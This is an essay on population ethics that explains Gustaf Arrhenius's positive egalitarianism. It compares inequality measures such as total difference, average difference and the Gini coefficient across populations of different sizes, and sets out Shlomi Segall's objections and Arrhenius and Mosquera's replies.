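# Gustaf Arrhenius on equality, priority and changes in population size

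## The question Arrhenius asks and how inequality is measured

In moral philosophy, egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Philosophers who study population ethics ask how good outcomes are when they contain different numbers of people. The two subjects overlap when an egalitarian has to judge which of two populations of different sizes is better in terms of equality.

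Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish professor of practical philosophy, became director of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm in 2014 and is best known for his work on duties to future generations and on democratic theory. In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* (2013), he asked how to judge the value of equality when population size varies, and criticised the usual measures of inequality. The chapter grew out of a summer academy on population-level bioethics in Geneva in July 2010, where he spoke on "Population Change and Inequality", according to the Institute's page *Gustaf Arrhenius*. It was published in late 2013 in Eyal, Hurst and colleagues' *Inequalities in Health*, which carries a 2014 imprint. Arrhenius ends up defending the idea that equal relations between people have positive value, and acknowledges a debt to R. Kawchuk, who had already suggested it in a 1996 thesis.

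Philosophers usually test their intuitions about inequality on populations of the same size, and economists developed the standard measures using such comparisons too. But health policies can change a population's size because, as Arrhenius points out, they prevent deaths and affect people's decisions about having children. A maternal health programme, for example, saves the lives of young women who go on to have children who would otherwise never have existed. To find out whether the programme made inequality worse, one has to compare a world that includes those children with a smaller world that doesn't. It is easy to compute a coefficient of inequality for each world, but much less clear whether the coefficients measure anything an egalitarian should care about.

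### Three populations

A population here is a list of lifetime welfare levels, one for each person. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is positive if the life is worth living and negative if the life is worse than neutral. The list might cover everyone who ever lives, the next generation, or only the people a policy affects.

Arrhenius opens with a diagram of three populations, drawn as blocks without figures. The numbers below fit his description.

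| Population | Welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (95, 95, 5, 5) | 200 | 50 |
| B | (50, 50, 50, 50) | 200 | 50 |
| C | (50, 50, 50, 50, 20, 20) | 240 | 40 |

In population A, half the people have very high welfare and half have lives that are only just worth living. Population B has the same number of people and the same total welfare, but everyone is equally well off. Most people would say that B is better than A, and since the two differ in nothing else, equality must be the reason.

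C is harder. It consists of the B-people plus some extra people whose lives are poorer but still worth living. There is inequality in C and none in B, and some would say that this makes C worse. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the agenda for population ethics, denied it. The inequality in C comes about by what he called mere addition: the extra people have lives worth living, they affect nobody else, and no injustice is involved. Inequality with that origin, Parfit held, does not make C worse than B. There is also more welfare in C. Even someone who grants that C is worse with regard to equality might doubt that this outweighs the extra 40 units. (C has the lower average as well, but Arrhenius puts that aside, because ranking populations by their average has very counterintuitive results when numbers differ.)

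Ranking populations by total welfare also has a drawback. If a higher total always makes a population better, then a population of ten people at welfare level 100 is worse than one of 1,001 people at level 1. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very high welfare, there is a better, larger one in which every life is barely worth living.

### What is being ranked

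We can ask three questions about a population: how unequal it is, how good it is if only equality and inequality count, and how good it is all things considered. The second question concerns its egalitarian value, and the third gives the overall ranking. Arrhenius discusses egalitarian value in the 2013 chapter and leaves the overall ranking to other work, including a 2009 chapter. The case of B and C shows why he separates the two. It is fairly easy to say that C is worse in regard to equality, but quite hard to say whether it is worse overall.

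The distinction between the amount of inequality and its badness is easier to miss. The American philosopher Larry Temkin, whose work Arrhenius builds on, gives an example in *Inequality* (2001), an essay that presents some of the main results of his 1993 book of the same name. In one pair of people, one is at level 1,000 and the other at 2,000. In a second pair, one is at 1,000,000 and the other at 1,001,000. The difference is 1,000 units in both pairs, so in a sense the amount of inequality is the same. But the poorer person is half as well off as the richer one in the first pair, and 99.9 per cent as well off in the second. Temkin concludes that the first inequality is worse. The amount and the badness can also differ because of desert, since on his view a deserved inequality is not bad, however large it is.

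A social scientist who wants to know whether inequality erodes social cohesion or slows growth needs to measure only how much inequality there is. Several of the measures below were originally meant to do this, but Arrhenius deliberately treats them as measures of inequality's value.

Keeping egalitarian value apart from the overall ranking also gives egalitarians their standard defence against the levelling-down objection. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, illustrates the objection by comparing (2, 1) with (1, 1). The equal population is better for nobody and worse for one person, so a theory that favours it because only equality matters must be wrong. Temkin accepts this but denies that it counts against his view. He thinks that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone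 is, but he doesn't think we should blind the rest, since equality is one value among several.

Arrhenius thinks it is fair to worry about whether anyone can judge equality alone, setting welfare aside. He answers that we can ask what we would prefer or choose if equality were the only thing we cared about. This works for A and B. It may be less reliable for populations of very different sizes, where intuitions about how many good lives there are could easily influence our judgments about equality. Much of the later dispute depends on intuitions of that sort.

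To simplify, he also assumes that everyone in the examples deserves their welfare equally, which removes the complication about deserved inequality. He uses "welfare" as a placeholder for pleasant experience, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of objective goods, and health may be either a source of welfare or a part of it. He also assumes that it makes no difference who the people are. Some philosophers think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, so they could not rank A and B without knowing whether the same individuals live in both. Arrhenius has argued elsewhere that such views help little with different-number cases, and he leaves them out.

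The use of lifetime welfare is more contentious than it looks. Temkin imagines two equally faithful servants of God. One lives in bliss for forty years while the other is wretched, and then they swap. Their lifetime totals are identical, so every measure of lifetime inequality, including those that follow, comes out at zero. Temkin still thinks an egalitarian has something to object to. He regards whole lives as one of several things to compare. The different-number cases do not seem to depend on this choice.

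### The measures

A population of three people with welfare levels (10, 20, 20) contains three pairs of people. Two pairs are unequal, each with a gap of 10, and one is equal.

The total difference, or TD, is the sum of the welfare gaps over all pairs:

TD = |10 − 20| + |10 − 20| + |20 − 20| = 20

The average difference, or AD, is TD divided by the number of pairs, which for n people is n(n − 1)/2. Here there are 3 pairs, so AD = 20/3, or about 6.7. Arrhenius takes both measures from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who in *The size of inequality and its badness* (2003) distinguishes the amount of pairwise inequality in a society, which corresponds to TD, from its degree. Rabinowicz offered TD only as a measure of the size of inequality, and he describes several ways in which its badness could differ from its size, for example if large gaps count for extra.

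The Gini coefficient, the measure economists use most, is also built from pairs. It equals TD divided by n²µ, where µ is average welfare. For (10, 20, 20), µ is 50/3 and n²µ is 150, so the coefficient is 20/150, or about 0.13. Dividing by the average makes it a relative measure, so if everyone's welfare doubles, TD and AD double but the Gini coefficient doesn't change. Temkin objects that, on any relative measure, a gap between levels 1 and 10 is exactly as bad as one between 100 and 1,000. He agrees that a given gap matters more among the badly off, but doesn't accept that a gap of 9 at the bottom matters as much as one of 900 higher up.

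Temkin starts from individuals and holds that anyone who is worse off than others through no fault of their own has a complaint. On one version of the view, people have a complaint against everyone who is better off than they are, the size of each complaint depends on the gap between the two people, and the badness of the inequality is the sum of all the complaints. In (10, 20, 20), the person at 10 has a complaint of 10 against each of the other two, who have no complaints. The sum is 20, the same as TD. Arrhenius treats this version as a restatement of TD, and Gustafsson follows him, adding only that the gaps must not be the fault of the worse off. Rabinowicz has reservations because Temkin holds that inequality is bad impersonally. Complaints belong to particular people, and Rabinowicz thinks a measure built from them suits a view on which inequality is bad for those people.

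### Temkin's Sequence

To see how the measures behave, Arrhenius runs them on a case that Temkin made famous. The Sequence is a row of populations of a thousand people each, with only two welfare levels. In the first, 999 people are better off and one is worse off. Moving along the row, one person at a time drops to the lower level, until a single person is left at the top. If k people are better off, the number of unequal pairs is k(1,000 − k). With levels of 20 and 10, the figures are these:

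| Better off / worse off | Unequal pairs | TD | AD | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 / 1 | 999 | 9,990 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 500 / 500 | 250,000 | 2,500,000 | 5.005 | 0.167 |
| 1 / 999 | 999 | 9,990 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |

By TD, inequality gets worse up to the middle of the sequence and then better again, and the two ends tie. One person has 999 complaints at the start, 500 people have 500 each in the middle, and 999 people have one each at the end. AD must give the same ordering, because it is TD divided by the number of pairs, which is always 499,500 for a thousand people. The two measures agree in this way whenever populations are equal in size, whatever the welfare levels, so same-number cases give no reason to prefer one measure's ordering to the other's.

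The Gini coefficient behaves differently from them, even when population size is fixed, because average welfare falls along the row. The coefficient is about twice as high at the end of the row as at the start, and it peaks when roughly 414 people are better off.

Temkin thinks verdicts other than "worse, then better" are also reasonable. One can hold that the Sequence gets better and better, because at the start a single person bears the whole burden, as if singled out for mistreatment, and the others could put things right while giving up almost nothing. Or one can hold that it gets worse and worse, because more and more people are at the bottom. Temkin reports that when he asks audiences for the worst periods of inequality in history, they often name medieval Europe, with its few nobles and its mass of peasants, which resembles the end of the Sequence. He finds at least twelve such strands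 in egalitarian thinking, of which TD and AD capture at most one.

That one has a consequence that Temkin admits is "somewhat dismaying". The actual world resembles the end of the Sequence. If one of the 999 is lifted out, the number of unequal pairs rises from 999 to 2 × 998 = 1,996, so by TD and AD the inequality roughly doubles. It keeps growing until half the population has moved up. An egalitarian can still favour lifting people out of poverty, but until then their reason has to be something other than equality.

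Measures that agree on which populations are more unequal can disagree on by how much, and this matters once an egalitarian weighs inequality against welfare. Gustafsson shows this by extending the levelling-down case. Compare a population of n people, with one person at level 2 and the rest at level 1, to a population in which all n are at level 1. According to TD, the inequality in the first population has a badness of n − 1, which grows without limit as n grows. Levelling down still takes one unit of welfare from one person and benefits nobody. To avoid calling it an improvement, however many people there are and however small the unit, a believer in TD has to give inequality practically no weight in the overall ranking. Gustafsson adds that a ceiling on how much inequality can count would not help, because it would still have to leave inequality with almost no weight in large populations.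 Egalitarians could instead accept that the world improves when the one slightly better-off person loses that advantage, but few will want to.

AD and the Gini coefficient avoid this. In the same population, AD is 2/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Each person added at level 1 therefore increases inequality as measured by TD but reduces it as measured by AD.

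## What the measures say when people are added, and what Arrhenius proposes

Copying a population is the simplest way to enlarge it, because the proportions stay the same. Adding an identical group to (10, 20, 20) gives (10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20). A third of the people are still badly off, and the gap between the two levels is still 10. But TD rises from 20 to 80, AD falls from 6.67 to 5.33, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.13.

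### Copying a population

Most economists would expect the Gini result. The rule behind it, which they call the population principle, is that inequality stays the same when a population grows and its proportions don't change. According to Arrhenius, the economist Hugh Dalton may have been the first to state it, in 1920. The rule is convenient because it lets a statistician compare a small country with a large one by looking only at the share of people at each level.

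Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, points out that the population principle can clash with another attractive rule, on which inequality is at its maximum whenever one person has everything. This second rule implies that the incomes (0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 4) are equally unequal, and the population principle implies that (0, 2) and (0, 0, 2, 2) are too. Together they imply that (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 2, 2) are equally unequal. This is hard to believe, because one could turn the first into the second by taking 2 from the rich person and giving it to one of the poor.

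Temkin objects to the principle on moral grounds, though he grants that it is very plausible and that several strands of egalitarian thinking support it. He argues that if undeserved inequality is bad, it must be worse when more people are badly off because of it, just as more pain is worse than less. He thinks that saying numbers count for pain but not for equality risks inconsistency once we have to combine equality and utility in one overall judgment, but he leaves the argument for this to his 1993 book.

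Arrhenius agrees with Temkin that the doubled population is worse. His reason is that it contains more badly-off people and therefore more complaints. Before the copying, one person had two complaints. Afterwards, two people have four each. Four of those eight complaints are between people in the same copy, and the other four are between a badly-off person in one copy and better-off people in the other. TD therefore quadruples when the population doubles. Arrhenius counts every pair, though an egalitarian who cares only about inequality within a single society might want to leave out the complaints between copies.

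AD falls for a more technical reason, which is that it counts only pairs of different people. In (10, 20, 20), the person at 10 has no equal, but after the copying there are two people at 10, who are equal to each other. Unequal pairs go from 2 to 8 while equal pairs go from 1 to 7, so the average drops. If we average instead over all n² ordered pairs, counting each person's gap to themselves as zero, the result is 4.44 both before the copying (40/9) and after it (160/36). As more copies are added, AD falls towards 4.44 but never below it. Economists sometimes multiply the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1) so that it reaches 1 when one person has everything, and this version also falls, from 0.20 to 0.16.

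### Adding better-off people

Arrhenius's other main test keeps one person at 10 and adds people at 20.

| Population | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs | TD | AD | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.17 |
| (10, 20, 20) | 2 | 1 | 20 | 6.67 | 0.13 |
| One person at 10, 999 at 20 | 999 | 498,501 | 9,990 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Arrhenius finds the thousand-person population better than (10, 20) in terms of equality, because it is very close to perfect equality, whereas (10, 20) is clearly unequal. He traces this intuition to the 498,501 equal pairs, which far outnumber the 999 unequal ones. AD and Gini give the same ranking, but TD gives the opposite one because it is 999 times as high in the larger population.

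But AD and Gini also rank (10, 20, 20) as better than (10, 20), and Arrhenius disagrees. The third person adds one equal pair and one unequal pair, and the person at 10 now has two complaints instead of one. Calling this an improvement implies that the new equality makes up for the new inequality, however large the gap, since AD drops by a third whether the gap is 10 or 10,000. Arrhenius thinks this gives equal pairs too much weight. So if one accepts all his verdicts, every measure fails in at least one case. TD fails on the thousand people, AD fails on the copying and on the third person, and Gini fails on the third person and does not change with copying.

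In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered* (2022), Arrhenius and Julia Mosquera, a philosopher at the same institute, find some support in Parfit for the verdict on the thousand people. In 1986 Parfit compared a population split evenly between levels 100 and 50 with one in which a small group is at 105 and a vast majority at 45. The gap is wider in the second, but he did not think its inequality was worse overall, because almost everyone there is equally well off.

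One can share the intuition without thinking that equal pairs are good. Arrhenius and Mosquera mention that it can also be explained by how much each better-off person would have to give up to make everyone equal. This is 5 units in (10, 20) but only a hundredth of a unit each among the thousand. On this explanation, the larger population is better because its inequality would be so easy to remove. But the third person's arrival would then be an improvement too, since each better-off person in (10, 20, 20) would have to give up only 3.33 units, and that conflicts with another of Arrhenius's intuitions. His case for something new therefore depends on both verdicts, and the one about the third person is less obvious.

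If the 998 newcomers were at 10 instead of 20, only one person would be at the top, but the numbers of pairs would be the same. Arrhenius and Mosquera say that much of their discussion carries over to this case, and the Gini coefficient again improves. This distribution has the same shape as the one at the end of Temkin's Sequence.

### Positive egalitarianism

Arrhenius proposes that egalitarians should care about equal pairs as well as unequal ones. On the view he calls positive egalitarianism, adding an unequal pair or widening a gap always lowers a population's egalitarian value, other things being equal, and adding an equal pair always raises it. Negative egalitarianism accepts the claim about unequal pairs and gaps but denies that equal pairs add value, so equality is merely the absence of something bad. Arrhenius and Mosquera describe this idea that equality is neutral as the received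 view.

They also offer two reasons for the proposal that do not depend on the test cases. One is an analogy with desert. Many people think it is bad when someone gets much less than they deserve, and also good when someone gets what they deserve. The other is that people usually favour equality rather than being indifferent to it, which is some evidence that it has positive value. The second reason seems weak, since people also favour the absence of pain, and few conclude that painlessness has value beyond sparing us pain.

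Arrhenius calls the proposal a sketch of a theory. It doesn't specify how much an equal pair counts against an unequal one, how to add the pairs up, or whether an equal pair is worth as much at a low level of welfare as at a high one. As Arrhenius and Mosquera stress, the proposal is compatible with any ranking of (10, 20) and the thousand-person population, so it allows Arrhenius's verdict but doesn't imply it.

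It does exclude some views, including the range measure, which depends only on the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person and not on how many people are in between. Strictly speaking, it also excludes the Gini coefficient, because adding an equally well-off person to a perfectly equal population leaves the coefficient at zero. But in Temkin's Sequence, positive egalitarianism gives the same "worse, then better" ordering as TD, because there are 498,501 equal pairs at either end and only 249,500 in the middle.

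### A linear version

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the definition allows. It is only an illustration, and not Arrhenius's own. Let each equal pair count +e and each gap of 10 count −1, with other gaps in proportion:

egalitarian value = e × (number of equal pairs) − TD/10

The value of (10, 20) is then −1, that of (10, 20, 20) is e − 2, and that of the thousand-person population is 498,501e − 999. So (10, 20, 20) is worse than (10, 20) if e is below 1, and the thousand-person population is better than (10, 20) if e is above 998/498,501, or about 0.002. Any e between those two limits gives both of Arrhenius's verdicts.

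With e = 0.9, three people at 20 are enough to make the population better than (10, 20), but with e = 0.01 it takes more than 200. Intuitions about the two ends of the row help little in choosing between these values of e, and few people probably have a firm intuition about where in the middle the change should come.

Copying (10, 20, 20) with e = 0.9 gives the following:

| Copies | People | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs | Value |
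|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | 34 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 55 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 72 | 81 | 0.9 |

Doubling the population makes it worse, as Arrhenius thinks it should, but each copy from the fourth on makes it better. This reversal has the same cause as the fall in AD. Because nobody counts as their own equal, small populations are short of equal pairs, and the shortage matters less as the population grows. If e is 0.8 or lower, every further copy makes it worse.

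Arrhenius welcomes this flexibility. He thinks the effect of copying should depend on the case, and that copying can be an improvement when the gaps are small and few people are on one side of them. Nine people at 19 and one at 20 form 9 unequal pairs and 36 equal ones. Doubling the population gives 36 unequal pairs and 154 equal ones. Inequality as measured by TD quadruples, but with e = 0.9 the egalitarian value rises from 31.5 to 135.

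The formula also conflicts with a principle that economists widely hold, that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one, without changing their order, must reduce inequality. Subramanian notes that many treat this as a condition for being a measure of inequality at all. Moving one unit of welfare in (10, 20, 20, 30) from the person at 30 to one of the people at 20 gives (10, 20, 21, 29). TD falls from 60 to 58, but the only equal pair is gone, and with e = 0.9 the value drops from −5.1 to −5.8. Lowering e does not help, because a small enough transfer will always narrow the gaps by less than the equal pair was worth. The problem comes from the fixed bonus for exact equality. Arrhenius's suggestion that rough equality could also have positive value might solve it.

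Levelling down becomes more attractive too. In Gustafsson's case, where one person is at 2 and everyone else is at 1, lowering that person to 1 makes every pair that includes them equal. The gain per pair is 0.1 if only the gap counts, and 0.1 + e if equality also has value of its own. With e = 0.9, the second gain is ten times the first.

### The Repellant Conclusion

Arrhenius claims a further advantage for his view: it might answer what he calls a devastating objection, which Temkin raised against his own way of adding up complaints. Temkin's method implies that for any population, however large and however extreme its gaps, there is some far larger population with only tiny gaps whose inequality is worse, even if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first. Temkin named this the Repellant Conclusion.

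Suppose that 500 people are at level 1 and 500 at level 1,000. TD is 249.75 million. Suppose instead that 16,000 people are at 2,000 and another 16,000 at 2,001. Nobody there has much to complain about, but 256 million pairs have a gap of 1, so TD is 256 million and the inequality counts as worse.

Arrhenius answers that the larger population also has far more equal pairs, and that their value can outweigh the badness of the small inequalities. In this example, the larger population has almost 256 million equal pairs, and with e = 0.9 its value is about +205 million, against about −25 million for the smaller one. His answer is harder to defend when e is low. With e = 0.05, which also gives both earlier verdicts, the badness of a gap of 1 exceeds the value of an equal pair, and the gap would have to be under half a unit for his answer to work.

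The escape fails altogether if everyone's welfare differs slightly. If 39,000 people are spread evenly between 2,000 and 2,001, TD is about 253.5 million, again more than in the population with the extreme gaps, and there are no equal pairs to offset it. With a narrower range, a larger population would have the same effect. The Repellant Conclusion requires only that some such population exists, so this one is enough to bring it back. This kind of population is also more realistic, because exact equality of lifetime welfare must be very rare. Counting near-equals as equals would block this version, so the escape seems to need rough equality, which Arrhenius raises only as a promising idea at the end of his chapter.

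It also requires that the summed value of equal pairs has no upper bound. Arrhenius mentions that his definition leaves open the option that the badness of unequal pairs might add up without limit while the value of equal pairs approaches an upper bound. In that case, the total badness of the small inequalities again becomes decisive once the population is large enough, even if it has only two welfare levels. AD avoids the Repellant Conclusion without any of these conditions, because an average gap cannot exceed the largest gap. But Arrhenius thinks it gives the wrong results on copying and on the third person.

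### Larger and smaller equal populations

Positive egalitarianism ranks (20, 20, 20) above (20, 20), although everyone within each population is equally well off. Arrhenius expects readers to find this bizarre. He answers that the larger population has more of what egalitarians should value, even though it is not more equal and the smaller one contains no more inequality. It follows that no population is perfect from an egalitarian point of view, since adding another equally well-off person could always improve it.

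An unequal population can even score higher than a perfectly equal one. In the linear version with e = 0.9, (10, 20, 20, 20, 20) has a value of 1.4 and (20, 20) has a value of 0.9. Arrhenius accepts this as well. He attributes it to a conflict between the pattern of welfare in a population and the number of equal and unequal relationships in it, both of which egalitarians might care about.

This clears up the apparent contradiction, but it will persuade only those who already think that the number of equal pairs matters. Temkin sees concern for equality as part of concern for fairness. There is nothing unfair about (20, 20), so on his view adding a third person at 20 removes no unfairness, and it is hard to see why an egalitarian of his kind would consider the addition an improvement in equality.

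## Objections to giving equality positive value, and the replies

The philosopher Shlomi Segall, who thinks equality is merely neutral, is the main critic of Arrhenius's proposal. He first attacked it in his book *Why Inequality Matters* (2016). Arrhenius and Mosquera drafted a reply and published a version of it as a working paper, *Positive Egalitarianism* (2019). Segall answered the unpublished draft in *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism*, which appeared online in July 2019. By then Arrhenius and Mosquera had submitted their reply to the same journal, *Utilitas*, which accepted it in November 2019 and printed it in the 2022 volume. The reply cites Segall's article only once, in a footnote about lives not worth living, so it leaves some of his later arguments unanswered.

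### The isolated person

Segall disagrees with Arrhenius about the case of a thousand people, with one at 10 and the rest at 20. He thinks the one person suffers almost a thousand times as much inequality as in (10, 20). In his view, the equality among the other 999 does not reduce that inequality and may even emphasize the person's isolation.

Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that they never held that equal pairs make unequal ones less bad. They agree that the larger population is worse in one respect, and claim only that the value of so many equal pairs may outweigh this. Someone who shares Segall's intuition can give equal pairs less weight and still be a positive egalitarian. To refute the view, they say, Segall would have to show that the value of the equal pairs never outweighs the badness of the unequal ones in such a case, even when the one person is at 19 and the other 999 are at 20.

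Adjusting the weights to suit Segall saves the definition but gives up Arrhenius's verdict about the thousand people, which his argument for counting equal pairs relied on. Segall does not have to go through the cases one by one, because if equal pairs have no value, no number of them outweighs anything. The version with 19 is still uncomfortable for him, since he has to say that its population of a thousand is much worse than (19, 20) with respect to equality.

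Any suffering that isolation causes the one person at the bottom is already part of that person's welfare, which is 10 in both of Arrhenius's populations. Mosquera (2017), in *An Egalitarian Argument against Reducing Deprivation*, develops a version of the isolation objection that doesn't depend on psychology. Two better-off people and two worse-off people form four unequal pairs and two equal ones. If one of the worse-off people moves up, there are three pairs of each kind, which is an improvement if we only count pairs. But the person left behind is now in all three unequal pairs and no equal one, whereas before everyone was in two unequal pairs. Mosquera thinks this is worse in one respect, because egalitarians should also care how unequal relations are distributed. She likens simple counting to the way utilitarians let some people's gains make up for others' losses, which John Rawls criticised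 for ignoring the separateness of persons.

On her view, each further unequal relation matters more when the person already has many. She gives no formula, but one can get the effect by squaring each worse-off person's number of complaints before adding them up. Here is what happens with ten people, five of whom start out worse off:

| Worse off / better off | Unequal pairs | Complaints per worse-off person | Sum of squares |
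|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 4 / 6 | 24 | 6 | 144 |
| 3 / 7 | 21 | 7 | 147 |
| 2 / 8 | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1 / 9 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0 / 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

Mosquera concludes that eliminating a deprivation such as poverty is ideal for equality, but that reducing it can make things worse in one respect. With squaring, lifting the first two people out of poverty increases the total, and lifting out each further person reduces it. She leaves open how much this concentration should count against a gain in equal pairs.

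Arrhenius and Mosquera say that only an extremely high weight on isolation would make the thousand-person population worse than (10, 20), and they call such a view radical. Whether it is radical depends on how much an equal pair is worth. Suppose each equal pair counts +e, as in the linear version, and squared complaints replace TD/10. Then (10, 20) still has value −1, and the thousand-person population has value 498,501e − 998,001, so it is worse unless e is above 2. Squaring may be too steep, since it makes one person with 999 complaints as bad as 998,001 people with one each. But if e is only 0.01, raising complaints to the power of 1.25 is enough to give Segall's verdict.

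### The progression case

Segall's other case keeps the number of people fixed at 1,000. In one population, 999 people are at level 50 and one is at level 1. In the other, the progression, there is one person at each level from 1 to 1,000. His intuition is that the progression is better with respect to equality, even though no two people in it are equal.

Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that negative egalitarianism also ranks the progression as worse, so the case can't be an argument against valuing equal pairs in particular. The first population has 999 unequal pairs, each with a gap of 49. The progression has 499,500 unequal pairs, and the gap is more than 50 in 450,775 of them. Every gap in the first population can therefore be matched with a larger one in the progression, and all the pairs left over in the progression are unequal too. The progression is also more unequal on the usual measures.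 TD is 48,951 in the first population and about 167 million in the progression, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.001 in the first and 0.33 in the progression.

Segall also misread Arrhenius as counting unequal pairs without regard to the size of the gaps. On both the negative and the positive view, a wider gap is always worse. Isolation doesn't support Segall's case either, because the person at level 1 in the progression is worse off than 999 others, just as in the first population, and most of the gaps are larger.

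His intuition may be about welfare rather than equality. The average is about 500 in the progression and 50 in the other population, and 950 people in the progression are better off than anyone in the other. People can easily prefer a population for its higher welfare and think they prefer it for its equality. Comparing the progression with a population of 999 people at 501 and one at 452 removes most of this difference in welfare. I doubt many people would still find the progression better in terms of equality.

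In correspondence, Segall suggested that the first population has a class division and the progression doesn't. Arrhenius and Mosquera answer that low welfare need not mean low class, since an aristocrat with a painful illness can be worse off than everyone else. They add that the people in the progression can also be sorted into a bottom, a middle and a top class. This second reply is less convincing, because any spread of welfare can be cut into groups, and people usually think of classes as separated by a visible gap. But even if the first population is worse in this respect, its class division would have to outweigh nearly half a million extra inequalities in the progression.

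### Rough equality

Temkin raised a more practical worry with Arrhenius and Mosquera. Two people almost never have exactly the same welfare, so the value of equal pairs might make no difference in any real case. They reply that other kinds of equality can be exact. Large groups already live under the same laws, for example, which matters to anyone who values legal equality. For welfare, which the test cases are about, they turn to rough equality.

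Arrhenius had illustrated the idea with four pairs. The pair (5, 10) might have negative value, (8, 10) neutral value because it is on the border of rough equality, (9, 10) positive value, and (10, 10) the most positive value. Arrhenius and Mosquera add that roughly equal people can "look each other in the eyes as equals", and that people who favour equality seldom mean perfect equality of welfare.

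A simple rule that fits the four examples gives each pair a value of 1 minus half the gap, so that they score −1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The value of a population is then the number of pairs minus half of TD. This is only an illustration, like the linear version, but it shows how much rough equality could help:

- (10, 20) scores −4, (10, 20, 20) scores −7 and the thousand-person population scores 494,505, so Arrhenius keeps both of his verdicts.
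- Moving welfare from a richer person to a poorer one, without changing anyone's place in the order, is always an improvement, because TD falls and the number of pairs stays the same.
- The 39,000 people spread between 2,000 and 2,001, whose tiny inequalities brought back the Repellant Conclusion, score about +634 million.

Segall argued that rough equality commits Arrhenius to preferring the progression, because the progression contains almost half a million small inequalities of neutral value, while the other population contains 999 big ones. But most of the inequalities in the progression are large. If the border between positive and negative value is at a gap of 2, only 999 of the progression's pairs are close enough to have positive value, 998 are neutral, and the other 497,503 are bad.

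One might also object that any border is arbitrary. Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that many theories need cut-off points, and that a border can be vague. It helps that value changes gradually here, so a pair just inside the border is barely better than a pair just outside it. But on the rule above, a population has positive value whenever its average gap is below 2, so with millions of people, moving the border slightly can turn a huge negative value into a huge positive one.

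### Equal lives not worth living

Segall imagines twins who would lead equally horrible lives, so bad that it would be better for them not to live. Creating them would produce an equal pair, so if equal pairs are good at every level of welfare, creating the twins would be good in one respect. Segall calls this a Sadistic Conclusion, a name that Arrhenius uses for a different result about overall rankings.

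Arrhenius himself noticed the problem in 2013 and suggested that equal pairs at negative levels might have no positive value. Segall thinks this restriction is ad hoc. It could be defended on the grounds that equality and inequality matter only among people whose lives are worth living, but that would imply that a change from (−10, −2) to (−2, −2) is no improvement in terms of equality, which Segall finds deeply implausible.

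He is right about that, but the example doesn't rule out a narrower restriction. If only the value of equal pairs stops at zero, and gaps below zero are still bad, the change is an improvement because it removes a gap of 8. The narrower restriction still lacks a reason for equality to lose its value at zero. One possible reason is that equality is good only when people are equal in something good. Arrhenius and Mosquera doubt this, because we also value sharing burdens equally and giving equal punishments for similar crimes.

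They therefore prefer to accept that creating the twins would be better in one respect, though worse all things considered. They think "better in one respect" objections prove too much. Suppose a life contains one minute of pleasure and is otherwise full of pain. A utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain must agree that adding this life is good in one respect, because of the minute of pleasure, but nobody counts that as a serious objection to utilitarianism.

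Segall accepts that levelling down can make an outcome better in one respect even when it is better for nobody, so he cannot reply that the equality does the twins no good. But the examples of burdens and punishments give little support to the claim that creating the twins has value. When two people share a burden, the burden already exists, and the alternative is for one of them to carry more of it. A negative egalitarian can say that sharing is better because it leaves neither person worse off than the other. To support the positive view, we would need a case where it is good to have more people carrying equal burdens, and I don't think these examples provide one.

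### Repugnant equality

Ten people at welfare level 100 form 45 equal pairs, and a thousand people at level 1 form 499,500. If an equal pair has the same value at every level, the thousand people are far better in terms of equality. The general result is that for any equal population with very high welfare, there is another with more egalitarian value in which everyone has the same very low positive welfare. Arrhenius and Mosquera call this repugnant equality, following Mosquera's doctoral thesis, and Segall calls it the Egalitarian Repellent Conclusion.

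Arrhenius and Mosquera don't find this counterintuitive, since it concerns equality alone and they reject the corresponding claim about the overall ranking. They also show how a positive egalitarian could avoid it by letting the value of equal pairs depend on their level of welfare. Each further pair would add the same amount of value at high levels, but at low levels it would add less than the one before, and the total would never exceed a fixed limit.

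Suppose that each equal pair at level 100 is worth 1 and that the total value of equal pairs at level 1 cannot exceed 40. Ten people at level 100 form 45 pairs and so score 45, which is more than any number of people at level 1 can score. Five people at level 100 form only ten pairs, so a large population at level 1 can still score higher. This result is enough to avoid repugnant equality as defined, which requires every population with very high welfare to lose, but some of the original discomfort remains.

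Segall thinks this solution is worse than the problem. Egalitarians commonly hold that a given gap matters more among the badly off, and Arrhenius allows for this too. In (9, 8, 3, 2), the top two people are one unit apart, and so are the bottom two. Segall argues that equality should matter more at the bottom, but the level-dependent view gives it less value there. He also argues from people's shares. The gap is a third of what the person at 3 has, but only a ninth of what the person at 9 has. And two equal people have half each whether they are at 2 or at 9, so their shares give no reason to value equality less in the lower pair.

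Arrhenius and Mosquera present their solution as analogous to the common belief that gaps count for more at the bottom, because in both cases value depends on the level of welfare. But their solution works in the opposite direction, since it makes equality count for less at the bottom. The two views can be combined. Closing a gap replaces an unequal pair with an equal one, so the gain includes both the removal of the gap and the addition of equality. Suppose a gap of 1 is worth −2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, while an equal pair is worth 0.1 at the bottom and 0.9 at the top. Ignoring gaps between members of different pairs, closing the bottom gap gains 2.1 and closing the top gap gains 1.9. If the bottom gap were worth only −1.5, closing the top gap would gain more.

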